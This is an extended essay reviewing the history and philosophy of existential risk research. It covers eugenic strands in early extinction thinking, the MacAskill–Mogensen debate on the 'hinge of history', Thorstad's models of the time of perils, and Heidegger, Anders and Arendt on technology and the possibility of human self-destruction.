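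In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Moynihan discusses Haldane's interest in "redirecting our own evolution" but does not mention its purpose. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics.

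Harper does not accuse today's researchers of plotting anything, and he points out that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. An argument with ugly origins can still be true, just as Ronald Fisher's statistical methods still work even though he was a eugenicist. But the omission is damaging in a book about moral progress. Some of the first people to take human extinction seriously concluded that the poor should have fewer children, and that belongs to the idea's history as much as Byron's comet does. Bostrom's 2002 paper still lists "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less gifted people might have more children, as a possible crunch, though he thought the process much too slow to matter.

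Émile Torres covers much of the same ground in *Human Extinction* (2023), with more attention to the events that changed people's minds. These include the discovery in nineteenth-century physics that the universe will run down, the hydrogen bomb, and the evidence published in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. The second half of the book is a history of ethical views about extinction, including the view that it would be good. Torres is one of longtermism's harshest critics and disagrees with Moynihan about much else, so their agreement that human extinction is a modern idea is stronger evidence than either's opinion alone.

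Whether this satisfies the critics depends on which kind of history they wanted. Hecker asked for the history of political thought, and both books partly provide it. Neither is mainly about who creates the dangers or who pays for the research. Beard and Torres's history of the field does cover the donors, the influence of effective altruism and the fear of losing funding, which is social history of a kind. But it mostly covers about twenty years of one small academic community, and two members of that community wrote it.

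Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is closer to a social history of catastrophe. Kemp compares the collapses of several hundred states and other societies over about 5,000 years. He calls them Goliaths, meaning hierarchies in which a few people use violence to control everyone else's labour and resources. He argues mainly that they weakened from within. As inequality grew, elites fought over the spoils and ordinary people became poorer, until a drought or invasion that the society might once have survived brought it down. Many people lived better afterwards, and skeletons from after the fall of Rome, for instance, are taller. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because people now depend on distant suppliers for food and medicine, and states have nuclear weapons.

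If Kemp is right, a list of hazards is not enough to estimate a risk, because the same drought can be harmless in one society and fatal in another. His evidence is hard to interpret, though, because taller skeletons may only show that fewer people were sharing the same land. Humanity also survived in all of his cases, so they are better evidence of how societies break down than of whether a breakdown would kill everyone.

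### The hinge of history

The field's urgency also depends on how different the present is from the past. Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher whom Schuster and Woods cite, objects that calling the present danger unprecedented overlooks what Indigenous peoples have already survived. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) objects instead that Parfit asserted his claim in print without ever arguing for it.

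MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, describes two views that could support it. The first is the time of perils, a phrase he takes from Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to handle that power, and the danger will fall once wisdom catches up or people have spread to other planets. The second, which he calls value lock-in, is that a coming technology, most likely artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings, will let whoever controls it, or the system itself, fix civilisation's values for good.

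To make the claim testable, MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good someone could do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them. His practical question is whether to spend now or invest. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future should probably wait, unless the opportunities are unusually good now.

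MacAskill then argues that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. On his argument, before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everybody who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill says that for a clinical trial with a barely significant result, this ratio is about three. Informal arguments about future technology cannot be millions of times stronger than that, so anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history has probably made a mistake.

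In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow us. If we knew that, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit's hinge is a period in which nobody knows whether those people will exist.

This uncertainty makes a large difference to the calculation. If $N$ is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of $1/N$ over all the possible futures. It is not 1 divided by the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. In that case, each of them has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the top million, and a tenth of that is

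$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{7700} = \frac{1}{77\,000}$$

This is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times larger than one in a million trillion, and ordinary evidence could overcome it.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but his figure comes almost entirely from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The tiny probability that MacAskill calculated still applies to the claim that, if we survive, we will turn out to have been the most influential people in an enormous history. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted this conditional claim.

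There is also some evidence that the present is unusual. MacAskill points out that everyone still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach almost everybody else. Economic growth also cannot continue for long at its present rate. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years it would be 10<sup>19</sup> times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to think they are alive today.

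MacAskill's other argument is that people become more influential as they learn more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing about asteroid impacts, so he would have done better to leave any charitable money to us. By the same reasoning, we should leave ours to our successors. Mogensen replies that earlier people shaped what later people believed and could do, which looks like a great deal of influence. MacAskill can exclude this influence only by classing it as investment, and he never clearly separates investment from direct spending.

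In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assess six definitions of the term from philosophers, futurists and activists, and add one of their own based on decision theory. They ask whether each definition centres on human agency, whether it is relevant to decisions, and what it implies about resources. None meets all three criteria. They recommend dropping the idea and discussing particular risks and decisions instead, since current existential risks deserve urgent attention whether or not this is the most critical moment in history.

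This seems right about urgency. A government facing a one-in-six chance of catastrophe would have every reason to act, whatever happened in other centuries. But Bostrom and Ord also think that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than work on poverty or disease because of the future it protects, and that claim does depend on what happens in other centuries.

### What is a safer century worth?

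Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out using a simple model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value $v$. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction $r$, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is $1-r$, the chance of surviving this one and the next is $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

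$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century goes up by $fr$. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to $v/r$. The gain is

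$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth $5v$, where $v$ is the value of one century, so the gain is $0.5v$. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth $50v$, so the gain is again $0.5v$. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove now, but the people saved are likely to die out sooner. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

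Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> lives over the next billion years. In Thorstad's model, with a risk of 20 per cent a century, the same reduction is worth 0.00000005 of a century, or 500 lives if ten billion people live in a century. Bostrom counts all 10<sup>16</sup> lives as lost if a catastrophe happens now, whereas Thorstad multiplies the value of each later century by the chance of reaching it.

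Thorstad then tries to make the stakes larger. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth $0.5v$ instead of $0.1v$. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth $4.5v$. The stakes become enormous under these assumptions only when the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same proportional cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries. Assuming that people today could reduce the risk in every future century at once does not raise the stakes much either. Starting from 20 per cent, a permanent 10 per cent cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth 45 centuries.

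The time of perils does much better. Suppose the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level $r_l$. If the safe period that follows is worth $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed one century. The second part is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut when the present risk is 20 per cent a century.

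| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

An action worth a tenth of a century in the simple model is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent. (Thorstad's text gives the later risk as 0.1 per cent at this point, but his formula and table require 0.01.) If the danger lasts fifty centuries, almost all of that gain disappears.

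In the bottom row, the risk is 0.01 per cent a century, which is Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, so human-made risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there. Humanity would then last another million years on average, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far.

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about present risk weakens the case for reducing it. This is too strong if the dangerous period is short. If each of $N$ dangerous centuries carries risk $r$, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of reaching safety by $fr(1-r)^{N-1}$, which is largest when $r = 1/N$. With two dangerous centuries and a very safe future after them, a 10 per cent cut is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent. With twenty dangerous centuries, it is worth nearly five times as much at 2 per cent as at 20. Someone who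 thinks the danger is severe but brief can therefore consistently believe that the stakes are enormous, though it is difficult to show that the danger will be brief.

### Will the danger pass?

It is easier to explain why existential risk has risen than why it would fall. Kattan notes in *Extinction risks and resilience* that natural risks have stayed almost constant throughout human history, while human-made ones have multiplied since the first atomic explosion. But if technology causes today's danger, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous. Anyone who believes in a time of perils has to explain why the trend will reverse.

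Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much, and he tries to work out how much unity could achieve. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population bears 5 per cent of the loss from a global catastrophe, so a world government that represented everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent it. But the risk would have to shrink by a factor of 2,000 to fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

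This underestimates unity. States build nuclear weapons largely because other states have them, so a real political union would remove a cause of the danger as well as increasing the motive to prevent it. But the union would have to last. States have existed for only about fifty centuries, whereas a risk of 0.01 per cent a century implies an average of ten thousand safe centuries. If Kemp is right that large hierarchies tend to become more fragile as they age, a world state looks like a poor foundation for a million years of safety. Perhaps people could make themselves safe without relying on a single institution, but how they would do so also needs explaining.

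The second argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 working paper, models existential risk $\delta$ as something that rises with the output of consumer goods $C$ and falls with the output of safety measures $H$:

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants. If both exponents are 1, for example, and consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, the risk halves. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense to devote more of their resources to safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under certain conditions, a society that uses its resources in the best way will push the risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. The risk may rise for several centuries first, which would produce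 a time of perils.

Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument available, but he doubts that it describes the risks that worry people most. In the model, danger comes from consumption, as it does with climate change. But engineered pandemics and misaligned AI come from advances in technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids because the same technology could be used to push one towards the Earth.

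Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally. Since protection from extinction is a global public good, the world will probably spend much less than the optimal amount. Spending might still rise enough to help, but the proof does not show that it would.

In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave only one argument, space settlement. A large asteroid could kill everyone on one planet but is very unlikely to hit two. But on Ord's estimates, natural hazards account for very little of the total risk. A spacecraft could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a few Martian colonists defeating a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that settlements in different star systems might have years of warning. However, people are unlikely to build them for thousands of years, and MacAskill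 thinks humanity may stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands. After twenty dangerous centuries, even the most favourable figure in Thorstad's table has fallen from 160 centuries to three.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This is a large gap, because many researchers expect the transition to advanced AI to settle humanity's future soon, for better or worse. If they are right, the dangerous period could be short enough for the first column of the table to apply. But safety would then depend on a power that nobody could remove, and if it governed badly, the result would be the permanent tyranny that Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as an existential catastrophe.

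The time of perils can matter even if none of these arguments is certain. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, and otherwise accepts the simple model, should value the 10 per cent cut in risk at about 16 centuries. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill suggested that even a 0.1 per cent credence in the hinge of history could justify spending significant resources as though it were true. On Thorstad's figures, a credence that low adds only 0.16 of a century to the 0.1 the action was already worth. It would add more only if the safe future were even larger, perhaps because people settle the galaxy. The argument would then rest on a tiny probability of an enormous value, and MacAskill admits that nobody has a good theory of how to weigh the two.

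Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, cutting that risk by a tenth would save about 130 million lives on average. That calculation does not depend on when the danger will end.

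## What had Heidegger, Anders and Arendt said about a species that can end itself?

Hecker thinks existential risk researchers could have learned most from three German philosophers who lived through the arrival of nuclear weapons. Martin Heidegger taught Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders in the 1920s. Arendt and Anders, a Jewish couple who later divorced, fled Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi party. All three believed that modern technology had changed what it means to be human. They disagreed about whether people could do anything about this change and how much it mattered that people might now kill everybody.

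### Heidegger: the world as stock

In his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that the usual view of technology as a means to an end is correct, both for a sawmill in the Black Forest and for a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. But he thinks a correct statement can miss what is most important about a thing. Hecker gives the example of describing the moon as a shiny object in the night sky, which is correct but not very informative.

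An old wooden bridge across the Rhine leaves the river much as it was, but damming the river for a power plant makes it appear as a supplier of water power. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), the bridge prompts people to contemplate the beauty of the water, whereas the plant makes the water valuable only as energy. Heidegger calls things that appear in this way "standing reserve", meaning stock kept available for use. An airliner on a runway is standing reserve because it is there only to provide transport on demand.

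Heidegger calls the outlook that turns everything into standing reserve "Enframing". It is a general understanding of what things are, which he traces to seventeenth-century European philosophy and science. He says it is "nothing technological", meaning that it is not a machine.

Heidegger thought that people would eventually see one another in the same way, and he already heard this in phrases such as "human resources" and "the supply of patients for a clinic". He also feared that people would stop noticing that Enframing is only one way of seeing. Someone who sees a forest as timber may still understand why others regard it as sacred, but if everyone forgot that it could be anything else, nobody would know that they had lost anything.

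Heidegger also thought that people did not choose to treat the world as stock. *The Question Concerning Technology* calls this "no merely human doing", because people are responding to how the world shows itself to them in their period of history. This is the most obscure part of his theory, and it is why he said so little about what anyone should do.

### Why managing the danger repeats it

Heidegger expected people to respond to dangerous technology by trying harder to control it. The closer technology comes to escaping them, he wrote, the "more urgent" their will to master it becomes. Hecker considers this a good description of existential risk research. To prevent a technological catastrophe, researchers propose to monitor and adjust more and more of the world, including laboratories, the climate, the paths of asteroids and perhaps the population itself. Every new danger then gives people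 a reason to extend the outlook that produced it. In *The Turning*, Heidegger adds that people overlook this because technology still seems to be a means they control.

Hecker finds the same assumption in the field's use of the term "dual-use" for technologies that can be used for good or harm. Since this is true of every technology, the label mainly implies that technology is neutral and that its users are to blame for any harm. This criticism is unfair to Bostrom, whose differential technological development depends on some technologies favouring defence and others attack, whoever owns them. But he does treat them all as means, which is the assumption Heidegger wanted to question.

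The field's definition of existential risk could cover much of Heidegger's worry. If people permanently lost the ability to value anything except as a resource, that might well count as a drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. Bostrom's example of a rich world with no conscious inhabitants is a similar catastrophe. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who wrote extensively on Heidegger, says that Heidegger feared physical destruction less than the devastation that would follow "if technology solved all our problems".

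Heidegger wrote that the explosion of the hydrogen bomb "means little" compared with the coming technological attack on human nature. In a 1950 lecture, he asked what people anxious about the bomb were still waiting for, "if the terrible has already happened". He said no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could slow or direct the course of history in the atomic age. He advised people to wait and to keep a more reflective kind of thinking alive.

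Hecker objects that an extinct species cannot recover a richer way of seeing the world, so anyone who shares Heidegger's concern should also care about extinction. Heidegger may have been a fatalist, or thought a fully technological world worse than none. He also believed that thinking about the future in terms of catastrophe and destruction was itself "technological behaviour". On that view, even asking how to prevent a nuclear war makes the deeper problem worse. Hecker concludes that the argument reaches an impasse, because Heidegger neglects the death of the species and existential risk researchers neglect the loss he feared.

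Heidegger's theory also does not distinguish between very different responses to nuclear weapons. A missile shield in orbit extends technical control over the world, while a treaty to dismantle warheads gives some of it up. If both are symptoms of the will to mastery, the theory gives no reason to prefer the treaty.

Heidegger's politics make it hard to regard this fatalism as purely philosophical. Hecker says early on that Heidegger's Nazi party membership casts doubt on his moral and political judgement, but uses his work because so much later philosophy of technology, including Arendt's and Anders's, builds on it. After the war, Heidegger told his former student Herbert Marcuse that he had expected Nazism to bring a "spiritual renewal of life in its entirety". Hecker suggests that Heidegger's later contempt for political action came from either disappointment or a wish to protect his reputation.

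Heidegger also said in 1949 that mechanised agriculture was "essentially the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Hecker calls the remark callous but takes it to mean that both come from the same technological outlook, not that they are equally bad. Even on this charitable reading, Heidegger's theory does little to help someone decide which dangers to fight.

### Anders: making and imagining

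Anders complained that Heidegger had devoted himself to rescuing "being" at a time of death camps and nuclear bombs, when the real task was to rescue human beings. Anders campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. The first volume of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being"), appeared in 1956.

Its best-known idea is that people can now make things whose effects they can neither imagine nor feel. Hecker calls this the "Promethean disjunction", and other writers call it the Promethean gap. Anders called modern people "inverted Utopians" because they cannot imagine the world they are producing, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot produce. He called the result apocalypse blindness, which can affect even someone who knows all the relevant facts.

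American planning for nuclear war shows what he meant. In 1961 the White House asked the military how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plan for general war. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who drafted the question, describes the reply in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) as a graph that began at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. When the White House asked about the rest of the world, including America's allies, the total came to about 600 million.

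Anders would say the planners knew what they were preparing but could not take it in. Nobody had hidden these figures or refused to produce them. A planner can add 50 million deaths to a total as easily as 50, but cannot grieve a million times as much. The work was also divided into ordinary tasks, so one officer could choose targets, another schedule aircraft and a third estimate fallout without any of them having to picture the whole result.

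The same case shows that imagination is not enough, because people cannot know which dangers to imagine without the calculations that Heidegger distrusted. The estimate left out deaths from fire, and nobody yet knew that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists discovered that possibility in the early 1980s by modelling the atmosphere. The planners of 1961 would not have pictured a famine in countries that no bomb had hit, however hard they tried.

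Existential risk researchers have come across Anders's gap in psychology experiments. In a 2008 paper on biases in judging global risks, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this insensitivity to number "scope neglect". Existential risk researchers usually advise people to trust multiplication over their feelings, whereas Anders wanted people to practise stretching their imagination.

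The multiplication is clearly better for dividing a budget between asteroids and pandemics. It is less obviously enough for people who are preparing a catastrophe themselves. The planners of 1961 knew how to multiply, but that did not lead them to abandon the plan.

### A respite without an end

Moynihan's history shows that Anders was wrong to think almost nobody before 1945 had seriously considered human extinction. Anders did know of one exception, a 1763 work in which Kant wrote that humanity's disappearance would be no great loss because nature would make up for it elsewhere. Anders could not understand how so great a moralist could accept this so calmly. Moynihan largely solves the puzzle by explaining that thinkers of Kant's time expected to find minds all over the universe.

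The atomic bomb gave people the means to cause their own extinction. Anders wrote that the future no longer "comes" and that people now have to make it. He meant that every further year of human life depends partly on a decision not to end it. People cannot forget how to build the bomb, so the danger can never disappear completely. Anders called the nuclear age a respite and thought the only remaining aim was to make "the time of the end endless".

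Anders was right that the possibility of humanity ending itself is permanent, but this does not rule out a time of perils or settle whether Ord's existential security is achievable. A danger can remain possible for ever and still become much less probable. If the risk keeps halving from one century to the next, humanity may well survive for ever.

### Shame before the machine

Anders also thought people were becoming ashamed of themselves in front of their machines. He called this Promethean shame, the shame of "having been born instead of having been made". When something goes wrong, people blame the operator or the designer, so the machine seems capable of perfection and the human looks like its defective part. He illustrated this with the Greek myth of Icarus, whose wings, in his version, could have conquered the skies if they had been able to drop him as ballast.

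Hecker applies this to the idea of agential risk, which Émile Torres put forward before becoming one of longtermism's critics. As dangerous technology becomes cheaper, Torres asked, who would destroy the world if they could? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have the means and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them during a century. The chance that at least one of them does is

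$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.63$$

Almost everyone in this example is harmless, yet the world will probably end. Martin Rees has speculated that there might be pressure to identify potential offenders from their genes and physiology before they act. The Oxford philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have called for the "moral enhancement" of humanity, perhaps with drugs or genetic changes. Hecker thinks such proposals reverse means and ends, since people once hoped that technology would improve their lives and now must improve themselves to make the world safe for technology. On this argument, the human perfection that earlier utopians wanted becomes a condition of survival.

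That conclusion does not follow from the calculation, because the risk also depends on how many people have the means. If only a thousand people had them, each as dangerous as before, the risk would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Keeping the technology out of most people's hands therefore works about as well as making everybody a thousand times safer. Bostrom's proposal to delay work on biological weapons is an attempt to change the technology rather than people. Promethean shame is a fair diagnosis mainly of those who assume that dangerous technology will spread whatever anyone does.

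### Arendt: action without an end

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt distinguishes making something from acting. A carpenter who makes a table knows in advance what it should look like, and the work ends when the table is finished. People act when they start something among other people, such as a strike or a revolution. They cannot know how others will respond or what further responses will follow, so an action has no definite end.

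Arendt argued that modern science had extended action into nature. Earlier craftsmen used materials that nature supplied, and built houses and cities partly to keep natural forces out, whereas nuclear scientists started natural processes that would not have happened without them. In her view, this was making nature as unpredictable as history. More careful planning could not prevent this, because "unpredictability is not lack of foresight" but part of what it means to act.

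Hecker's example is the climate. Scientists understand it better than ever, but its state in a century now depends on what billions of people do. Hecker also uses Arendt's argument against researchers who hope for stability at technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a state of nearly complete control over nature. They are thinking of technology as something like a house, which people can finish and then live in, but if Arendt is right, that much control would bring nearly complete unpredictability.

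That conclusion is too general. Pushing an asteroid off course removes a danger without starting much that could run out of control, whereas releasing a genetically altered organism that reproduces in the wild may start something that nobody can stop. Arendt's distinction would be useful to researchers deciding which technologies should come first. Differential technological development would seem to favour a vaccine that spreads from person to person, because it is defensive, but whoever released it could not withdraw it.

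Arendt's second worry about science was what she called alienation from the earth. Since Galileo's telescope showed that people could not trust their senses about the heavens, scientists had learned to look at the earth as if from a point far out in the universe. They could now also do things that nobody, including themselves, could express in everyday language, so citizens could not properly debate those things.

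Existential risk researchers often adopt this distant view, as when Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief". They can defend it as a correction to people's usual neglect of the future. Hecker, following Arendt, replies that the distant view is not neutral either, because the conditions that give human lives meaning look arbitrary from that distance.

### Can wisdom catch up?

Ord thinks humanity is in danger because its power has outgrown its wisdom. His view resembles cultural lag, a theory among sociologists in Arendt's time that technology had moved ahead of social institutions, which now had to catch up. Arendt called the lag a "red herring". She thought modern science had separated what people can do from what they can understand, so more effort in the social sciences would not close the gap.

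If she was right, Ord's hope for a wiser humanity is hard to sustain. But people do not have to understand everything about a technology to control it. Few campaigners against nuclear tests in the 1950s could have followed the physics, but they understood that fallout was getting into children's milk. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

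Other writers of the period were more interested in such political questions. In *Nuclear Realism* (2016), Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest group Anders with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the historian of technology Lewis Mumford and the international relations scholar John Herz. These "nuclear realists" believed that the hydrogen bomb had made existing politics unrealistic. Herz argued that a state could no longer protect its people behind its borders because missiles could fly over them. The nuclear realists distrusted both the strategists who hoped to manage the bomb through deterrence and those who expected ordinary diplomacy to cope with it.

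The predecessors of existential risk research did not share a single philosophy of technology. Hecker quotes a 1924 essay in which Russell already says something close to the theory of cultural lag, and Russell's later campaigning has more in common with Ord's book than with anything by Heidegger. Hecker therefore makes the field look more distant from its predecessors than it was by choosing Heidegger and two of his students to represent them.

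### Many people, not one Man

Arendt's most useful idea for this subject is plurality. She argued that the world is shared by many different people, not one Man. Each sees it from a different position and can start something the others did not expect. Politics exists because they have to live together despite these differences.

Plurality makes it hard to treat humanity as a single agent. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Atlantic and one country can try to deflect it. If the attempt only partly succeeds, the asteroid may hit another country that was not in danger before. One government would then have decided to put another country's people at risk, perhaps against their will, though people might later say that humanity had taken a risk to save itself. Ord's picture of humanity as a young agent who needs to become more patient and prudent leaves out who gets to decide.

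Arendt's point does not rule out collective action. A country whose many people disagree can still sign a treaty, because it has procedures for deciding who may sign on its behalf. Humanity has no such procedures for most purposes. People could set some up, though Arendt thought a single world government with a monopoly on force would be a tyranny and would end politics.

Humanity is also hard to treat as one object. A biologist can establish whether the species has died out by counting it as a single population, but a researcher who wants to measure humanity's potential has to combine the different things people hope for into a single total. Researchers can do this with a theory of value for comparing those hopes. From Arendt's point of view, people would still have to argue about that theory, since nobody stands outside the plurality and can settle it for everyone.

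Arendt thought that the threat of extinction affected politics long before any bomb fell. In a 1954 essay she discussed the slogan that it is better to be dead than a slave. She argued that people can be brave in war because they will die one day anyway and because others will survive to remember them. A war that might kill everyone removes the second condition, so an appeal to courage no longer makes sense. More recently, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has similarly suggested that if people knew everyone would die thirty days after their own deaths, much of what they now do would seem pointless to them.

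### The missing meaning of "existential"

In the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods complain that they have never seen anyone in existential risk research discuss what "existential" means. Researchers use it simply as the adjective for existence. Philosophers such as Søren Kierkegaard and Simone de Beauvoir were interested in what it is like to exist as a person who has a body, depends on other people, will die, and has to make sense of life without any guarantee that it has a purpose.

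On this view, finitude (the fact that life is limited and easily lost) helps give life meaning. People have to care for themselves and one another because they can lose what they have. Bostrom treats mortality as one of the problems a posthuman future would solve. Schuster and Woods conclude that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential".

As it stands, this criticism is largely a play on the word "existential", since the field could call itself the study of terminal risks and keep the same theories. But the criticism rests on a serious claim that people who escaped death and dependence would lose something essential to a human life.

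Ray Brassier, a philosopher on the left who favours using technology to remake the human condition, objects to treating its limits as fixed. He asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts". Schuster and Woods reply that people have no obligation to remake themselves, and that powers great enough to change the human condition could also destroy everything on the planet. The first reply shows that people may choose to stay mortal, but it doesn't show that mortality is good for them, and the second is itself an argument about existential risk.

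Schuster and Woods also report an informal poll of transhumanists by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who found many of them "clearly existentialist in outlook". These transhumanists wanted to go beyond human limits to live more meaningful lives. Schuster and Woods think this is self-defeating, but it may only show that people who agree that life needs meaning can disagree about whether death helps to provide it.

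The existentialists' view of finitude is directly relevant to Bostrom's claim that a permanent failure to become posthuman would be an existential catastrophe. The dispute does not affect every part of the field, since someone can try to prevent a pandemic without knowing whether mortality is valuable.

### Does the field need these authors?

An existential risk researcher could reply that the field has a practical purpose, which is to keep people alive. On this view, someone working out how to stop terrorists from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus does not need a theory of being, and studying Heidegger would take time away from that work. Schuster and Woods concede that "existential thought alone will not stop natural or human-made catastrophes".

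For much of the field's work this is a good answer. Medical researchers develop vaccines without first settling what health is, and Anders himself thought that preventing nuclear war was more urgent than understanding "being". Researchers can also sometimes reach the philosophers' useful ideas on their own, as Yudkowsky did with scope neglect.

The answer is weaker when researchers recommend changes to society as a whole. Bostrom has considered global surveillance as a way to stop small groups from destroying the world. Arendt's work bears on the practical question of whether this would succeed. She had studied governments that tried to make their subjects predictable, and she argued that only "the total abolition of action" could get rid of unpredictability. She added that even a government that ruled by terror could never be sure of its own future. The officials who ran the surveillance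 would still be able to act, and would have far more power than the people they watched.

Bostrom recognises that global control could lead to permanent repression. Arendt's argument gives a further reason to doubt such control, which is that it might not deliver the safety meant to justify it. She does not prove that it would fail, since surveillance might stop many attacks without making everyone predictable. But anyone who proposes such a system has to include the likely behaviour of its own officials when estimating the risk.

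## What does "humanity" mean in this research?

Existential risk researchers use the word "humanity" in at least five ways, sometimes on the same page. This is often harmless. If an asteroid kills everyone and nothing comes after, the species and its future end together, so researchers don't need to specify which one they mean. The difference matters when something survives, such as a society of machines or the subjects of a permanent tyranny.

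### Five meanings

In the plainest, biological sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when its last member dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this definition of extinction strictly, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count, and one that left everybody sterile would count only when the last survivor died. It is less clear when humanity began. In an interview about *The Precipice*, Ord gives the age of *Homo sapiens* as 200,000 years but allows for "an even broader definition of humanity" that would make it older.

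Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay from a research group in the field, quotes his reason. He sees no ground for thinking that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". Suppose people change so much over the next half-million years that they could no longer have children with anyone alive today. A biologist might call them a new species. But if every generation brought up its children and passed on what it knew, nothing has gone wrong, even though the change would count as a catastrophe under a definition tied to the species.

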